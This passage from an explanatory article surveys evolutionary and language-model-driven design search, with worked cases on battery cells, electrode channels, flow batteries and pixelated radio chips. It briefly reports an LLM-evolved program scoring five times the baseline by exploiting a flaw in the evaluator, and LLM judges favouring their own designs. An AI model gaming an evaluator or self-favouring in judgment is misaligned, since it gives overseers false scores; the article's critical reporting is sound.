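| Random search | 300 | 4.053 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 300 | 3.596 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Evolution strategy | 300 | 3.557 | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Agent, Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Agent, Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Agent, Opus 5.5 | 50 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

The agent's main advantage was speed, because it needed fewer simulations. Its best design was only about €8,000 cheaper over 25 years than the evolution strategy's best, and Buonanno and colleagues consider such differences small next to the uncertainty in their assumptions. The agent also didn't make the search cheaper, because each simulation took only about seven seconds and a run with Opus cost around two dollars. The same reduction in simulations would be worth far more if each one took an hour.

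The agent had information that its competitors did not use, including a breakdown of costs after every simulation and a file of prices and efficiencies. Removing the file made little difference, and Opus still found the best design in eight of ten runs. The experiment cannot show how much of the agent's success came from reasoning about the results and how much from design rules it had learned in training.

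Two of the Sonnet runs show the risk of keeping only one design. The best design has a 700-kilowatt heat pump, but these runs ended with an 800-kilowatt one because the agent drew a conclusion early and never retested it. A population might have kept a few designs with the smaller pump.

### Agents that leave the designing to an algorithm

A language model can also run the search without proposing any designs. Mashak and Schrum gave five models a description of each engineering problem and let them choose an established algorithm, its population size and its way of handling constraints. The models could look at the results and restart with different choices until they had used up the allowed evaluations. Each model had 10 runs per problem, and four standard algorithms each had 30 runs with default settings.

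Across four problems, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen matched or beat every standard algorithm on both overall measures of quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash beat three of the four algorithms but not SMS-EMOA. Part of the gain came from better settings (Qwen usually picked the smaller population), so an engineer who tuned the settings by hand might close much of the gap.

No model was consistently best, and Qwen did significantly worse than SMS-EMOA on a rocket injector. Claude started every run with NSGA-II, and Mashak and Schrum attribute this choice to the many engineering papers that use the algorithm. An engineer who asks a model for advice may therefore get the same conventional method that a colleague would have suggested.

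Lu, Malof and Padilla (2025) at Duke University gave agents more of the work in *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Metamaterial Modeling and Inverse Design*. A metamaterial is a material whose fine structure, more than its chemistry, determines how it responds to light or radio waves. The task was inverse design, in which an algorithm looks for a structure that produces a desired behaviour. The agents started from a desired spectrum and had to find 14 dimensions of a repeating pattern of four elliptical blocks.

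One agent planned the work and another checked the input files. A third wrote and trained a surrogate model that predicts a pattern's spectrum, requesting more training data when needed. A fourth passed the surrogate to a gradient method that human researchers had written in advance. The method adjusted the pattern's dimensions until the predicted spectrum matched the target. When the group had a coding agent attempt this last step itself, a human designer's result was more than 100 times better.

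The agents' surrogates were nearly as accurate as those of human experts, with average squared errors of 0.0013 and 0.0015 against 0.0012. But their finished designs were worse on average. Over 100 target spectra, the errors were 0.0018 and 0.0014 in two trials, compared with about 0.0009 and 0.0003 in two earlier human studies. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the settings of the gradient method, which the agents could not adjust.

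Duke University's *"Virtual Scientists" Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025) adds that the agents' best designs were comparable to the experts', and argues that the goal is one great design. That is a fair point if the engineer can tell which design is great, and in this case a numerical simulation could identify it.

### Which models search well

A model that is good at solving a problem outright is not always good at improving a solution step by step. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning routes, packing items into bins and finding equations that fit data. For each task, every model started from the same population and produced ten candidates in each of 30 generations. The group ran each model twice on each task, which gave 72,000 candidates in total.

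A model's performance without any search predicted part of its final result. The share of attempts that improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results. The models that searched best made small changes to good solutions and improved them often. Weaker models kept producing novel candidates that led to no improvement, and novelty had no measurable relation to the final score.

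Zhang and colleagues tested whether steady refinement caused the better results by replacing some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a model that was about as capable on its own but refined less reliably. On route planning and bin packing, the results got steadily worse as the weaker refiner's share rose. The effect was less consistent on a prompt-writing task. The researchers acknowledge that swapping models may also change other things, so the experiment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

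These findings seem to conflict with the maze and island experiments, in which protecting unusual designs helped a search escape from dead ends. The set-up may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues always bred from the top fifth of the population and stopped after 30 generations, so a novel but weak design had little chance to lead to better ones. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may rank differently. An engineer can check by running a few models briefly on the real problem and counting how often each one improves the best design. A cheap model is worth including, because a mid-sized Mistral model gave some of the best value in the study.

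### Comparisons with simply asking again

A language model with strong knowledge of a field may find a good design just by answering the same question many times. Evolutionary search is worth its extra complexity only if it beats repeated sampling on the same budget, and several studies in 2026 tested whether it does.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled, spending $20 per method on each problem. One method asked a model afresh each time and kept the best answer. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected some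 of these results. But Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the group had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The same study found that the design space mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the first.

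*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), from Oracle, tests a method between repeated sampling and evolution. The method keeps only the best program so far, asks the model for many edits to it, and adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well. With a small open model, it set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles, beating AlphaEvolve by about 0.005%, in under five hours on eight graphics processors. For the same number of model responses, it beat repeated sampling on circle packing and tied with it on a problem about sets of numbers. Beck and colleagues also tried adding archives and ways of encouraging diversity, but found these unnecessary. They did not run AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve on the same budget, so their results do not show that the larger systems do unnecessary work.

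A comparison that gives each method the same budget can still be misleading if the budget is counted in proposals. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. One evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contained the parent and other programs, while a fresh sample used only 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution about six times as much computation.

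With equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem where repeated small edits kept improving the score. Oved and colleagues say that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes", but its average lead fell only from 9% with equal proposals to 7% with equal tokens. The biggest apparent win, a score five times the baseline, disappeared because the program had exploited a flaw in the evaluator. The comparison also ended while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a longer one might have favoured evolution.

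In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same IBM group showed how unreliable single runs are. On a data-transfer planning task, EvoX ranked last of three systems after one run each and first after forty runs each. Most published comparisons rely on one to three runs.

Token counts are a good way to compare search methods when evaluating a design takes almost no compute, as is usually the case for mathematical puzzles. In engineering, an hour-long simulation can use far more compute than the prompt that led to it, and six extra samples would add six hours of simulation. It is then fairer to compare methods by number of simulations, which favours careful edits over fresh guesses. An engineer could sensibly start with some fresh samples, then repeatedly edit the best one, and add a population of designs if progress stalls.

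### Why the score has to come from outside the model

All these systems need something other than the model's own evaluation to tell good designs from bad ones. Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output, so a model that judged its own designs might accept a weak one and reject a better one from an engineer.

Buonanno and colleagues describe a study by Liu and Dong in which a language model proposed capacities for transport hubs and decided for itself which solutions to keep. In one round, it discarded a solution that was better according to the true costs, which it could not see. In AutoEnergyDesign, a script decided which solutions to keep by comparing two numbers.

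This bias may affect the co-scientist's tournaments less as long as a model wrote all the hypotheses, because there is then no human work to undervalue. The problem would return if a scientist entered her own idea.

An external evaluator keeps the model's preferences out of the score, but it can still be wrong. In mathematics, the evaluator can be a computer proof checker. Google DeepMind used one in December 2026 to verify theorems from a team of Gemini 4 agents. Engineers have to rely on simulations and physical tests, and an evolved design can score higher by exploiting errors in either.

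## A worked case: designing a lithium-ion battery cell

Ageing a real battery cell to the end of its life can take years, so engineers who want to compare thousands of designs have to simulate most of them. In September 2026, Zhu, Zou and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden published a search of this kind in *Timescale-aware surrogate-assisted multi-objective optimization of battery cell design*. They started from a commercial lithium-ion cell and looked for versions that store more energy, charge faster and lose capacity more slowly. They found some that did better on all three counts in simulation, but did not build any of them.

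### The parts of a cell and why its goals conflict

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, each a thin porous layer on a metal foil, and a separator that keeps them from touching. A liquid electrolyte fills the pores. The electrodes consist mostly of small particles of active material, which store lithium. During charging, lithium ions leave the particles of the positive electrode, travel through the electrolyte and enter the particles of the negative electrode, while electrons flow through the charger. Discharging reverses both flows.

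The Chalmers group started with the LG M50, a cylindrical cell with a capacity of 5 amp-hours. It contains a rolled-up strip about 1.6 metres long and 201 micrometres thick. The two electrodes account for 161 micrometres of that thickness, and the foils and separator for the other 40. The positive electrode is made of NMC811, an oxide with eight parts nickel to one part each of manganese and cobalt, and the negative electrode is graphite mixed with silicon oxide.

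Zhu and colleagues scored each design on three measures. Energy density was the energy stored per litre, counting only the volume of the layers and not the casing. Charging time was the time needed to go from 10% to 80% full. Capacity loss was the fraction of its capacity that a cell lost over 200 cycles of charging and discharging:

capacity loss = (initial capacity − capacity after 200 cycles) / initial capacity

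Most changes that improve one of these measures make another worse. Thicker electrodes store more energy per litre because the foils and separator take up a smaller share of the volume. If both electrodes of the LG M50 were 20% thicker, their share of the strip would rise from 80% to 83%, allowing about 3% more energy per litre. But ions would have further to travel, and diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so crossing an electrode would take about 44% longer.

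Reducing the porosity makes room for more active material but narrows the paths through the electrolyte. In an electrode that is 32% pores, 60% active material and 8% binder and other additives, cutting the pores by a fifth, to 25.6%, allows 11% more active material. By a common rule of thumb, the speed at which ions spread through the pores is proportional to the porosity to the power of 1.5, so this cut would reduce that speed by 28%.

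Smaller particles help a cell charge faster because lithium travels a shorter distance inside them. Reducing the radius by 20% cuts the diffusion time by 36%, but it also gives the same amount of material 25% more surface to react with the electrolyte. On the negative electrode, these reactions build up a film, the solid–electrolyte interphase, which uses up lithium and gradually clogs the pores. More surface can therefore mean faster ageing, although smaller particles are also under less mechanical stress as lithium moves in and out.

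### Setting up the search

The design space had 12 parameters. Each electrode had five: its thickness, its porosity, the radius of its particles, the most lithium its active material can hold, and a coefficient for how much the winding pores slow the ions. The other two were the corresponding coefficient for the separator and the concentration of salt in the electrolyte. Each parameter could vary by up to 20% above or below its value in the LG M50. The search could therefore adjust the existing cell but not switch to another chemistry or cut channels into an electrode.

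Zhu and colleagues generated 1,500 designs with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into 1,500 slices and uses every slice once. They simulated these and the original cell, 1,501 designs in all, in PyBaMM, an open-source battery simulator. They used a detailed model for energy and charging time, which each need only one simulated charge or discharge sequence, and a simpler model for the 200 ageing cycles. They kept 1,427 designs and discarded the other 74 because a simulation failed, the cell could not charge to 80% within its voltage limit, or the calculated capacity loss was zero or negative.

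They then trained surrogate models on these results. For each measure, they tried three kinds of machine-learning model and kept the most accurate. They tested each model on designs they had left out of its training data.

| Measure | Variance explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy density | 92.7% | 1.8% |
| Charging time | 92.0% | 3.7% |
| Capacity loss | 77.0% | 9.8% |

Capacity loss was the hardest to predict because it combines several ageing processes over 200 cycles and is a small difference between two much larger numbers.

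Zhu and colleagues then ran a sensitivity analysis to find out which parameters were worth changing. They calculated total-order Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in a score involves a given parameter, either alone or in combination with others. The radius of the negative electrode's particles had an index of 0.459 for capacity loss but only about 0.01 for energy density and charging time. The thickness of the positive electrode mattered more for energy density (0.249) and charging time (0.302) than for capacity loss (0.086). An engineer who ranked parameters by energy density alone would have held the particle radius constant and lost the most powerful means of slowing ageing. The group avoided this by keeping every parameter that ranked highly on at least one measure. This produced six sets of parameters, ranging in size from two to nine.

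They searched each set five times with NSGA-II, the standard algorithm for several objectives, using 400 designs and 400 generations. The searches required about 4.8 million scores in total, which would have been impractical with the full simulations. The surrogate for capacity loss consists of decision trees, so its output changes in steps, and a gradient method would have worked poorly on it. But NSGA-II's crowding distance is less reliable with three objectives than with two, and the group did not report trying another algorithm.

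### What the search found

When the surrogates predicted that a design would beat the original cell on all three measures, the group ran it through the original simulations. They kept it only if the simulations confirmed all three improvements. The table shows the best confirmed design for each goal.

| Design with the | Energy density | Charging time | Capacity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest energy density | +12.49% | −5.89% | −0.62% |
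| shortest charging time | +1.84% | −28.73% | −43.48% |
| lowest capacity loss | +4.00% | −12.95% | −99.31% |

No single cell stores the most energy, charges fastest and ages slowest. The one that stores the most energy ages almost as fast as the original, and the one that charges fastest stores hardly any more energy than the original. When all nine parameters could vary, the median confirmed design stored 4.2% more energy per litre than the original, charged almost 20% faster and lost 39% less capacity.

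Most of the gains in energy and charging came from four parameters: the thickness of each electrode, the particle radius in the negative electrode, and the lithium limit of the positive electrode. When only these varied, the best improvements were 9.24% in energy density and 22.13% in charging time. A manufacturer might reasonably accept slightly smaller gains to make fewer changes to its process.

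The winning designs also usually had a positive electrode about 20% thinner than the original and a somewhat thicker negative electrode with smaller particles. This was true even of the designs with the most energy, although engineers usually make electrodes thicker to store more energy. Zhu and colleagues explain that a thinner positive electrode reduces the volume of the cell, while changes to the other parameters make up for the lost capacity. An engineer adjusting one parameter at a time might have stopped after thinning the electrode, because that change alone reduces its capacity.

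### How close the surrogates came

Zhu and colleagues do not list the surrogates' predictions for the winning designs next to the re-evaluated scores, or report how many candidates failed the re-evaluation. Readers therefore cannot tell how far off the surrogates were on the winning designs, where accuracy matters most. The average errors in the earlier table come from designs spread across the whole space, and a surrogate can be much less accurate at the extremes, where a search tends to end up.

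Indirect evidence suggests that the search missed good designs. When the number of adjustable parameters rose from six to seven, the best gain in energy density fell from 10.47% to 9.04%. The best design in the larger space cannot be worse, because that space still contains every design from the smaller one. The group attributes such reversals to chance in the search, errors in the surrogates and the filtering of candidates afterwards. If a surrogate wrongly scored a good design as worse than the original cell, that design never reached the full simulation. Re-evaluation therefore helps to avoid accepting bad designs but cannot recover good ones that a surrogate has already rejected.

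It also only partly prevents false acceptance, because the group re-evaluated the designs with the same simulations that had produced the training data. Re-evaluation would expose errors in a surrogate, but not in the simulated physics.

### Why the 99.31% figure needs care

This figure comes from the re-evaluation, not directly from the surrogate. But the surrogate explains only 77% of the variance, which makes it less certain that the search found the best designs. The bigger problems are the size of the numbers and what the simulation left out.

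The designs in the data set lost between 0.03% and 0.65% of their capacity over 200 cycles. Even if the original cell was at the top of that range, a reduction of 99.31% would bring its loss down to 0.0045%, or about 0.2 milliamp-hours out of 5,000. That is roughly a seventh of the smallest loss in the data. Zhu and colleagues warn that very small losses can depend on the simulator's numerical tolerances, which is why they excluded designs with zero or negative losses from the training data. The surrogate therefore had no examples with losses as small as the winning design's, and the simulator itself may be unreliable at that scale. The result supports the view that the design ages slowly in this model, but it does not justify giving the reduction to two decimal places.

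Two hundred cycles are also a small part of a battery's life. Carmakers commonly consider a cell worn out when its capacity falls to between 75% and 80% of its original value, and every simulated cell lost less than 1%. The group chose the first 200 cycles because the original cell loses capacity fastest then. A process that starts slowly and speeds up later would not affect the score.

The ageing model included growth of the surface film, clogging of the pores and mechanical damage to the active material. It left out lithium plating, in which lithium collects as metal on the negative electrode instead of entering the particles. Zhu and colleagues justify this by assuming that future battery-management systems will prevent plating. The assumption is convenient for a study of fast charging, which makes plating more likely. The simulated ageing cycles also used only half the current of the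 charging test, enough to fill the original cell in about an hour. The search therefore never measured how a cell ages under regular fast charging.

The charging figure also needs care, since every design received the same current and a cell with less capacity could reach 80% sooner simply because it had less to fill. Zhu and colleagues note that charging time is closely linked to capacity in this test. Charging each cell at a current proportional to its capacity would separate the effect of a better design from that of lower capacity.

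A simulator that includes the right processes still needs the right inputs. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Battery-Sim-Agent*, point out that many of a cell's internal properties are expensive or impossible to measure without destroying it, so engineers estimate them by fitting a simulation to measured voltages and capacities. Very different sets of values can fit the same measurements almost equally well. Two simulators could therefore give similar results for the existing cell but different results for a new one. The Chalmers group used values based on experiments with the LG M50, which is a good starting point, but their winning designs differ from that cell. A useful check would be to repeat the simulations with several sets of values that all fit the LG M50 and see which designs still win.

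### Channels in an electrode

The Chalmers search changed the dimensions of a familiar structure, whereas a group at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado used a genetic algorithm to generate patterns of channels for a laser to cut into an electrode (Usseglio-Viretta, Weddle and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizing Fast Charging and Wetting in Lithium-Ion Batteries with Optimal Microstructure Patterns*). The group wanted to know where the channels should go. Channels give ions an easier route, but each one removes active material and so reduces capacity.

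For fast charging, the group scored each pattern by the average distance from the electrode material to the nearest channel, because simulating the electrochemistry of every pattern would have taken too long. Shorter distances were better. They limited the channels to 5% of the electrode's volume. Some researchers already used holes in a hexagonal arrangement and expected that arrangement to be best, so this problem served as a test of the method.

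The group first tried it on grids of up to 8 by 8 squares, where a computer could check every possible pattern. The largest grid had 4.4 billion patterns. The full check took 115 hours, while the genetic algorithm found an equally good pattern in 18 seconds. On the full-sized problem, with a population of 100,000, the algorithm found a slightly irregular hexagonal pattern in about ten hours. The researchers recognised the shape, so they could improve on it without further search. They calculated the score of a perfectly regular version and found that it was better.

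Usseglio-Viretta and colleagues report that the hexagonal pattern is about 6.25 times as efficient as straight grooves on the distance score, which does not measure charging speed or any other aspect of battery performance. They assume that shorter distances allow faster charging but say they do not know by how much.

The factor of 6.25 may be too high. On the small grids, the best pattern was only about three times as good as grooves, and the dimensions of the larger problem suggest a similar factor. The larger pattern had 33 holes, each 50 micrometres wide, in a square with sides of 667 micrometres, so the holes covered about 15% of the surface. Grooves of the same width and coverage would repeat every 343 micrometres and leave the material between them 73 micrometres from a groove on average. That is 2.7 times the average distance in the algorithm's pattern, which was about 27.5 micrometres.

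The second problem, which had no expected answer, was how to arrange channels that help the electrolyte soak into the electrodes. This soaking can take days during manufacturing and adds to the cost. Channels can speed it up if they connect to the edges where the liquid enters. The genetic algorithm produced branching networks that look like cracks in dried mud. Long channels alternate with short ones, and side branches usually leave at right angles. In the model, channels that took up 1–2% of the electrode's volume cut the average distance to the liquid by a factor of 5 to 20.

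The pattern was unfamiliar, but Usseglio-Viretta and colleagues could explain why it scored well. It spreads the channels evenly, so few places are far from a channel. A side branch also covers part of the area that the next channel would otherwise have to reach, so that channel can be shorter. For round coin cells, a much simpler pattern of alternately long and short straight lines pointing towards the centre scored almost as well, so an engineer who distrusted the evolved pattern could have used the simpler one with little loss.

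The evidence for the mud-crack pattern is weaker than the evidence for the hexagons. The exhaustive check covered only the charging problem, and the wetting model ignored how fluid flows. The group said it had made electrodes with both kinds of channel in its laboratory, but the study gives no performance measurements for cells with the evolved patterns.

### Flow batteries and whole packs

In a flow battery, pumps push liquid electrolyte through porous electrodes. Small pores provide a large surface for the reactions but make pumping harder. *A versatile optimization framework for porous electrode design* (van der Heijden, Szendrei et al., 2024) combines a genetic algorithm with a model that treats the electrode as a network of round pores joined by tubes. Mutation changed the size of a pore, and in some runs pores could also merge or split. Each run lasted up to 1,000 generations.

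The evolved electrodes had wide passages in the direction of flow, with many small pores beside them. Across all the cases, the simulated pumping power fell by about 51–77% and the electrical power rose by about 8–39%. The combined score favoured lower pumping power and gave electrical power less influence than its name suggested. When the group scored electrodes on pumping power alone, they got similar results. Scoring designs on one goal alone is an easy way to check whether a combined score balances two goals.

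The best structure also depended on the liquid electrolyte, so an evolved electrode can be called best only for the electrolyte used in the simulation. With a vanadium electrolyte, an electrode based on a commercial carbon paper produced far more current than one based on a regular grid. With an organic electrolyte that conducts ions poorly, the grid produced twice as much current as the paper at the same voltage. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that the usual ways of making these electrodes, such as paper-making and weaving, cannot reproduce the evolved structures. They suggest 3D printing, or using the idea of wide passages to improve ordinary electrodes.

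Carmakers often need to adapt an existing battery, much as the ST5 engineers had to adapt their antenna to a new orbit. Song, Michalek and McComb tested language models on this task in *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign* (October 2026). They began with the cheapest design they could find for an 84-kilowatt-hour car battery pack and changed one condition at a time: cobalt became more expensive, the car had less room for the pack, charging had to take 30 minutes instead of 60, or the vehicle needed 130 kilowatt-hours.

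In some runs, a language model suggested starting designs to a conventional algorithm or selected which features to leave unchanged. In others, it chose each new design itself, based on the simulator's results. The combined approach found workable designs as often as conventional algorithms, including a genetic one, with 80% fewer simulations. It also tripled the share of runs that ended close to the best cost. The most effective way to use the model depended on what had changed. All the results come from a cost and performance simulator, so they show that the approach reaches a simulated optimum faster, but not that the optimum is more reliable.

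### Searches that ended in the laboratory

Other projects have made and tested what their software proposed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery*, present ChatBattery, which uses language models to look for better positive-electrode materials. They asked a model to modify the formula of NMC811 by adding elements and changing proportions. Software rejected known compounds and any whose theoretical capacity was no higher than the starting material's. The accepted formulas became starting points for a second round.

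This produced 100 formulas, of which 89 were different. The group kept the 29 whose electrical charges balanced best, then dropped the nine with the most elements. They used a language model to compare the remaining 20 in pairs and predict which would have the higher voltage, then synthesized the top three.

After three cycles, the three new materials stored 174, 169 and 160 milliamp-hours per gram, compared with 135 for the group's NMC811. Three cycles are far too few to show how long a material lasts. The NMC811 sample also seems to have been poor, because good samples usually store 180 or more. The best new material contained unidentified impurities. The experiment shows that the software can suggest working materials that chemists can make, but it is weak evidence that those materials are better than what manufacturers already use.

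Kim, Wang and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed ElectrolyteGPT, a model that generates complete electrolyte recipes, including the proportions of salts and solvents. They made some of the mixtures and tested them in lithium metal batteries, according to the university's *"ElectrolyteGPT" can generate new formulations for battery development* (2026). Several performed as well as the best existing electrolytes, but none is reported to have outperformed them.

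In 2020, Peter Attia and colleagues searched for better ways to charge a cell rather than better cell designs. They tested ten-minute charging schedules, chosen from 224 options, on commercial cells and used software to predict each cell's life from its first 100 cycles. The search took 16 days, whereas testing every schedule to the end of a cell's life would have taken more than 500.

None of these three projects used an evolutionary algorithm in the usual sense. Attia's group used Bayesian optimisation, and ElectrolyteGPT generates recipes from patterns learned in training. ChatBattery comes closest because it modifies earlier candidates over two rounds, but those candidates only had to pass the capacity test and did not compete to become parents. The laboratory successes therefore support computer-aided battery design in general, while the evidence for evolved cells and electrodes in the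 Chalmers, Colorado and Eindhoven studies still comes only from simulations.

### From a simulated optimum to a cell that people can trust

A factory first has to be able to make the design. Several of the best Chalmers designs had parameters at or near the 20% limits, so the search may have stopped at the edge of the permitted range instead of at a true optimum. Some parameters are much easier to change than others. A manufacturer can coat an electrode more thinly, but substantially increasing the maximum amount of lithium it can hold per unit of material may require a different material.

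The search also varied the parameters independently, which can produce combinations that no manufacturer would choose. Engineers normally give the negative electrode slightly more capacity than the positive one, because lithium that doesn't fit in the particles can plate onto the surface as metal. In the electrodes that Usseglio-Viretta and colleagues studied, the margin was about 5%, and they worked out how deep to cut the channels on each side to preserve it. Zhu and colleagues did not set such a limit, but they list it among the constraints that a wider search would need. They also did not report testing whether their designs still perform best when a coating is slightly too thick or the particles vary in size. The ST5 group included a test for manufacturing errors in its score, and a battery search could do the same.

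If a factory can make the cell, the next step is to build some and cycle them. Full life tests run to about 1,000 cycles and take months or years. Researchers at the University of Michigan have software that needs only 50 cycles to predict when a cell will fall below 90% of its design capacity, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026). The software chooses which prototypes to build and test, works out physical properties from the results and compares them with data from older batteries. It then predicts the lives of the tested cells and uses those predictions to estimate the lives of unbuilt designs. The researchers estimate that this takes about 2% of the time and 5% of the energy of normal testing.

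The preprint *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (2025) describes software that learned from public data on small cylindrical cells of 1.1 to 3.5 amp-hours, then predicted the lifetimes of large flat cells of 73 to 84 amp-hours. Using early data from 51% of the prototypes, the software had an average error of 7.2%, or 72 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000.

Such a prediction would be a quick way to check the Chalmers designs, using measurements from real cells instead of simulated ageing alone. But the method assumes that new cells age in broadly the same way as older ones, which is less certain for a design that an algorithm has pushed to an extreme. It also predicts when a cell will fall to 90% of its original capacity, while a car battery usually stays in use until 75–80%. A manufacturer could use the predictions to choose a few promising designs and run full tests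 on those.

Safety needs separate tests, because none of the three scores in the Chalmers search measures it. In abuse tests, engineers overcharge, overheat, crush or short-circuit cells to see whether they catch fire. The main danger is thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that release more heat. The winning designs often have smaller particles, which expose more surface to the electrolyte, so a design that ages slowly in normal use could still behave worse when it overheats.

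Lithium cells generally also have to pass United Nations transport tests, known as UN 38.3, before companies can ship them. These cover low air pressure, temperature changes, vibration, shock, external short circuits, and impact or crushing, along with overcharging and forced discharge for rechargeable types. Passing them is evidence that a cell is safe to transport, but gives little indication of how long it will last or how it will behave in a car crash.

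None of these tests requires anyone to explain why a design works. Engineers can judge a cell with an unfamiliar structure by the same criteria as a conventional one and, if it passes, accept it without relying on its simulated score.

There seems to be no documented case of engineers dismissing a working battery design because nobody could explain it, though this could plausibly happen. The evolved designs described above are not good examples, because their creators could explain most of their main features and nobody has shown that they work in a real cell. A crude filter early in the search is more likely to eliminate a good design. ChatBattery discarded 60 of its 89 formulas based on a charge calculation that Liu and colleagues call approximate. Some of those materials might have worked, but nobody made them.

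## Designs that work although no one can say why

The researchers who evolved new battery electrodes could explain most of the features that the search produced, but some engineers who use similar methods on radio chips say they cannot explain their designs at all. A design can be unexplained in several ways, sometimes more than one at once, and some are more worrying than others. Engineers may understand the physics of a design well enough to predict its behaviour without knowing what any part of its shape is for. They may not recognise the principle that makes it work. Or the design may depend on something that nobody controlled during the search, such as room temperature.

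### Radio chips with unreadable layouts

A radio chip has pieces of metal between its transistors that pass some frequencies, block others and carry the signal from one stage to the next. A designer normally assembles these passive networks from spirals, straight lines and other familiar shapes with known functions, and adjusts their sizes in simulation. The pixel method instead starts with a grid of small squares, and a computer selects which ones to fill with metal.

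Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University did much to develop this method. The group trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern would behave, as a substitute for full simulation. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023) describes an amplifier whose output network looks arbitrary. The finished chip worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, delivered 47 to 89 milliwatts and had an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%.

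In December 2024 the group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a more general version in *Nature Communications*. It produces complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Sengupta said of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Some layouts are faulty, and human designers still have to correct them.

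*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a surrogate works with a genetic algorithm. A Doherty amplifier has one transistor that works all the time and another that turns on only for the strongest parts of the signal. The circuit that combines their outputs is hard to design because it has to suit both situations. The group, from Tampere University and Chalmers, built this circuit from a grid of 15 by 15 pixels on a circuit board. They simulated about 75,000 random patterns and trained a neural network on the results to serve as the surrogate. The genetic algorithm then bred new patterns, and the neural network scored each one in less than a millisecond. In each generation, the algorithm kept the ten best patterns and replaced up to 30% of the population with random ones.

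Zhou and colleagues built two amplifiers that differed only in their combiners. At full power, one was 71–73% efficient and the other 75–76%, while the five published amplifiers in their comparison ranged from 48% to 70%. At a quarter of full power, where a Doherty amplifier is meant to be efficient, their two reached 56–64% and the published ones 34–55%. Most of the published amplifiers worked at different frequencies, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much more efficient the new ones are.

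### Flipping pixels one design at a time

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California work with several layers of metal at once. This gives the search more freedom but makes each simulation 10 to 20 times slower, and Chenna estimates that generating enough data to train a surrogate would take decades. They instead run the full simulation every time and try to keep the number of runs small.

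Chenna and Hashemi (2025), in *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, start from a simple layout and make 4 to 12 copies, flipping up to ten random pixels in each. They simulate all the copies and keep the best one if it improves on the current design. Otherwise they discard the copies and try other flips. Only one design survives each round, so this is not a population search. The method resembles that of the single agent that designed the energy system in Naples, except that the changes are random. For some filters, they started with a population, a "swarm" of 14 conventional filters that moved towards the best layouts found so far, and then switched to flipping pixels.

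One of their tasks was to design a power combiner, which merges the outputs of two amplifiers. They used three metal layers and two layers of vertical connections, which can exist only where there is metal above and below. Each position in the grid can therefore be filled in 13 ways, and with 88 independent positions there are 13⁸⁸, or about 10⁹⁸, possible layouts. The search found a design that beat the published combiners in their comparison after simulating only 250 to 500 layouts, which took six to ten hours. Good layouts must therefore be fairly common, or at least easy to reach in small steps.

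The combiners exist only in simulation, but Chenna and Hashemi had filters made by Tower Semiconductor, a commercial foundry, and the measurements closely matched the simulations. The filters performed about as well as many published ones but did not beat the best conventional designs. However, Chenna and Hashemi aimed to show that the search could produce several different layouts for the same job, and they had not tuned the filters for peak performance.

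The amplifiers are better evidence that the method can compete. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, an article for USC by Gruet (2026), describes layouts with up to seven layers and amplifiers with an efficiency of over 30%. A conference abstract that matches this description, *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, reports a measured output of more than 54 milliwatts from less than 0.08 square millimetres of chip.

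Hashemi compares the layouts to QR codes. "At this point, we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work," Chenna told Gruet. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, also said he could not explain why the computer's designs were better than his own.

### Why the physics is still known

Neither of them means that physics cannot explain how the chips behave. The search found the layouts by simulating electromagnetic fields, and the finished chips behaved much as the simulations predicted.

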